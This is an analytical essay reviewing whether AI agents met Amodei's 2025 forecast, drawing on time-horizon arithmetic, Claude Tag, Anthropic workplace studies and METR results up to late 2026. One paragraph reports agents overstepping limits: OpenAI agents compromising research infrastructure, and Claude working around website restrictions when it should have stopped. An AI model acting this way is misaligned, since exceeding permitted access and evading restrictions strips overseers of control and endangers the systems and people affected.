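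A horizon of about five hours sounds close to a working day. To see what it would mean for a manager, suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, where the hours are those a skilled person would need. With a 50% horizon of $h$ hours, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If $h$ is 5, the agent has about a 13% chance of failing in each hour. It completes an eight-hour task, a full day's work, with probability $2^{-8/5}$, or about 33%. For 80% reliability, the task can be no longer than about 1.6 hours.

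The assumption of constant risk fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet quite well but Opus 4.5 badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 55 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 18 minutes, and the measured figure was about 20. For Opus 4.5, the assumption implies an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR measured 27 minutes, slightly less than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than the assumption implies, while METR's curve suggests it would be somewhat more reliable on long ones, with a success rate of roughly 43% on an eight-hour task.

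Between February and November, the length of task that Anthropic's best model could complete half the time grew about fivefold, but the length it could complete 80% of the time grew by only about a third. The gap is the main reason to be wary of the headline 50% figure, because the 80% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to check in "every once in a while".

This arithmetic can't safely be applied to other office work. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Current models finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but fail at some jobs that a person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

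### Was 2025 the year of the agent?

Many commentators concluded that 2025 wasn't the year of agents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that the industry should expect a decade of agents rather than a year. His standard, an agent that one could treat like an employee or an intern, was close to Amodei's. He thought existing agents fell short because, among other things, they used computers poorly and couldn't retain what people taught them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in the New Yorker in December that agents had failed to live up to the industry's predictions for the year.

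The best counterargument concerns programming, and Karpathy himself supplied some of the evidence. In January 2026 he wrote that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November but left about 80% of it to agents in December. He is only one programmer, and an unusually skilled one, but he had been publicly sceptical two months before.

Daniela Amodei also dated the change to around the turn of the year. In a January 2026 interview with Sixth Street, she called Opus 4.5 a big step up and described programmers who used Claude Code whenever they worked. Her interviewer then brought up the disappointed year-end reviews. She also said Claude could now open, move and restructure the files on a person's computer, which "was just not possible, literally in December". She exaggerated, since Claude Code could already do this for anyone willing to use a terminal. She may have been thinking of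 Cowork, the version for people who don't program, which Anthropic launched in January.

Her other remark, that this was "truly the first time we've seen Claude capable of significant agentic abilities", is harder to reconcile with the forecast. If she is right, the agents Anthropic sold for most of 2025 were not very strong versions of what Amodei had described, and the first serious candidate arrived about five weeks before the end of the year.

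## 2026: agents in workplace chat, and the forecast of AI better than almost all humans

At the end of 2025, the agents closest to Amodei's description still worked mainly for programmers, and for one person at a time. Within six months, Anthropic had released products for non-programmers and for groups.

### Cowork and Claude Tag

Cowork, the version of Claude Code for people who don't program, came first, as a research preview in January 2026. The user chooses a folder in which Claude can read, edit and create files. A user might ask it to turn photographed receipts into an expenses spreadsheet, for example. Cowork could do much of the document work Amodei had described, but it still took instructions from a single user.

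Claude Tag, released in beta to business customers on 23 June 2026, lets co-workers use Claude in Slack as a member of their team. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), an administrator first decides which channels, tools and data Claude can reach. Anyone in a channel can then type "@Claude" and a request. Claude breaks the task into stages, works through them and posts the result in the thread.

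Everyone in a channel shares the same Claude. A product manager could ask on Monday why sign-ups had fallen, and an engineer could add in the same thread that the sign-up form had changed on Friday. Claude remembers what it has read in the channel, so nobody has to explain the background each time. In an optional "ambient" mode, it follows up on neglected threads without being prompted. It can also schedule tasks for itself and work on a project "over hours or days", which is almost exactly the phrase Amodei used on the Davos panel.

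Tag, as Anthropic advertises it, is the product Amodei described. But the announcement gives no success rate for those long projects, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic designed Tag to do than of how reliably Tag does it.

Tag also came almost six months after the end of 2025. Quartz reports that Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, told Reuters that "a lot of the capabilities did exist" and that she thought the powerful part was being able to tag the agent like a co-worker. Amodei had forecast that "capabilities" would come in 2025, so a defender could argue that they did and that only the ability to tag the agent came late.

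The argument is fair for coding but weak for the rest of Amodei's forecast. Wu, speaking in June 2026, didn't say which capabilities had existed six months earlier. Tag runs on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Amodei also forecast that agents would deal with co-workers, so a shared agent in the team's chat is more than packaging.

Sources disagree about what a 65% figure for Tag measures. Anthropic wrote that its internal version of Tag creates 65% of the product team's code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, cited Wu in reporting that Tag approves and incorporates 65% of the changes the team submits. Quartz likewise has it "reviewing and merging" them. The difference matters for supervision, because a person may still read every line Tag writes before it goes live, but perhaps nobody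 reads the changes Tag approves. Two separate measures are unlikely to both be exactly 65%, so there is probably only one figure, which someone garbled. Anthropic's written version is safer to use, since both press versions paraphrase Wu.

### How often a person has to check in

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from a study of Anthropic itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines personnel records, logs of agent use, calendars, Slack threads and hiring scorecards with interviews of 17 employees, as Dominguez (2026) describes in *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

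Agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people in March 2026. By August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was nineteen to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). OpenAI reported that in October its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

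Human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This figure doesn't establish whether they failed the "every once in a while" condition, because it doesn't measure how long agents worked between waits. An agent that works for 12 minutes and then waits for 48 has spent 80% of its time waiting, and so has one that works for eight hours and then waits for 32 because its manager is busy elsewhere.

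The interviews suggest that interruptions were frequent. The phrase "army of Claudes" in Quiroz-Gutierrez's title came from one employee. An engineer quoted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein 2026) compared the agents to children who report a juice box that needs opening with as much alarm as a bleeding finger. A competent human colleague can usually judge when an interruption is worthwhile, but Hochstein argues that the agents can't because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing.

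Some of the strain comes from the number of agents. If each one needs five minutes of attention an hour, which most managers would consider light supervision, someone who runs six of them spends half of every hour checking. Amodei described a single assistant, so each agent might match his description even while its user has little time for anything else. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

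Employees also couldn't read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read one week of a person's agent output at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The engineering figure works out at more than six million words, too many to read even in all 168 hours of a week, so engineers had to leave most of it unread whether or not they trusted it. According to the Korean summary, programmers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is reassuring, but it doesn't account for mistakes that nobody noticed.

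Another Anthropic measure is closer to the forecast's wording. By the company's estimate, the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. On this evidence, the kind of delegation Amodei described was happening by the summer of 2026 but covered only about a quarter of the work. The estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

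Anthropic is also an unusual employer because its staff build the agents, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. However, the engineers weren't randomly assigned to adopt agents, and more code isn't necessarily more useful work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the report's framing and the motives behind it because Anthropic was about to list its shares.

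Evidence from other firms is less dramatic. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise roles around AI, which they rarely have to do for a new human colleague.

Light supervision is also less attractive if agents do things nobody asked for, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported such cases in 2026. In July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. These cases show that clear instructions don't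 always keep an agent within its limits, though the companies found them among a very large number of agent runs, so they aren't evidence that a typical task is dangerous.

### Time horizons in 2026

The length of tasks that agents could complete grew faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

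The 12-hour figure was imprecise, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and few of them were long enough to tell good models apart. METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

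A 40-hour working week is about eight times the horizon METR gave Opus 4.5 a year earlier. But it probably still means that the model succeeds on tasks of that length only about half the time. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the same ratio applied to GPT-6 Astra, it would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about four hours. That would still be a large improvement, and would let a manager hand over a morning's work.

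The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-6 Astra, the range would be about 17 to 92 hours, and even the low end falls within Amodei's "hours to days".

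All of this applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity, as METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

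### Did the longer forecast slip?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei returned to his longer-term forecast, writing that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away but might take considerably longer. In June he spoke of a year or two more of scaling, which means training models with ever more computing power.

| When he spoke | What he said | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Davos panel | by 2026 or 2027 | end of 2026 to end of 2027 |
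| January 2025, Journal House | two or three years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| June 2026 | a year or two more of scaling | June 2027 to June 2028 |

The forecast didn't slip between January 2025 and January 2026, because Amodei shortened his estimate by a year as a year passed. His June wording puts both ends of the range five months later, but "a year or two" is too imprecise to be strong evidence of a slip. If he still says one to two years in January 2027, the forecast will have slipped by a full year.

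The January 2026 forecast also has a harder target. It is for "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and that is considerably harder to achieve than AI better than almost all humans. Because the date stayed the same, the newer forecast is bolder than the original.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed with Amodei on a panel at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He argued that coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas a chemist may have to run an experiment. He also thought models still could not come up with the right question to ask.

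By October Hassabis had become more optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that he put artificial general intelligence two to three years away, between October 2028 and October 2029. That is sixteen months later than Amodei's June window, a small gap given how loosely both men define the goal.

### The evidence in December 2026

The most impressive evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next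 day.

In January 2025 Amodei had said only that models were starting to match PhD students in areas like mathematics. If anything, he was too cautious about mathematics. Still, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and the result fits Hassabis's argument fairly well, because the question came from Bernhard Riemann and a computer could check the answer.

Agents have been less impressive at ordinary research inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two days before the proof, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

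These results are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a working week. The discrepancy may be partly because METR times people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and works faster. A task that takes the researcher three hours could take a newcomer a day or more. Real research tasks are probably also messier than METR's. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

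OpenAI had sounded more confident in September, when it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition included the words "under human direction", which makes the claim consistent with the November figures. Help Net Security notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

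A 46% success rate shows that agents can't yet replace OpenAI's researchers, but it is little evidence against Amodei's forecast, taken literally. He said "almost all humans", and almost all humans would complete none of those tasks. Because most people are bad at any given specialism, his forecast is easier to meet in specialist work than in work that most adults do competently, such as remembering what a client said last month or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood. An agent that failed at those everyday tasks half the time would be worse than almost everyone.

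### Two views of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the remaining gaps could close quickly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

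That deadline matches the end of Amodei's original range, and their target is harder than his because it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks. If they are right, the odds that Amodei's forecast comes true for office work should be somewhat higher than 35–65%.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence is a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, most of which reach the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027 and one in mid-2028.

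This relies heavily on one assessment. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. That doesn't count against Amodei's longer forecast, because an AI could be better than almost all accountants for years before most firms reorganised their accounts departments around it.

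Their other argument does count against it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's results on judgment point the same way. (Expert reviewers would reject most people's papers too, so this again shows agents falling short of specialists more than of almost all humans.)

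The two groups disagree most about whether progress on checkable work will spread to everything else. AI research is itself partly checkable, because a new training method either improves a model's scores or doesn't. If agents can speed up that work enough, they may help produce models with better judgment. If progress depends mainly on choosing what to try, faster experiments will help much less. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This favours Lifland and colleagues only slightly, because it comes from the recollections of one company's staff.

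All of this evidence concerns work done on a computer, and even the AI Futures Project's most ambitious milestone covers only white-collar jobs. "Almost everything" would ordinarily include physical work such as cooking, nursing and plumbing, which the agents in these tests cannot do. Amodei seems to have meant something narrower. At Journal House he placed robotics in a later stage, when AI would "eventually" be better than all humans at everything. On that reading, the 2027 deadline applies to cognitive work. If it also covers physical work, the forecast requires an advance in robotics, for which mathematical proofs and coding agents provide little evidence.
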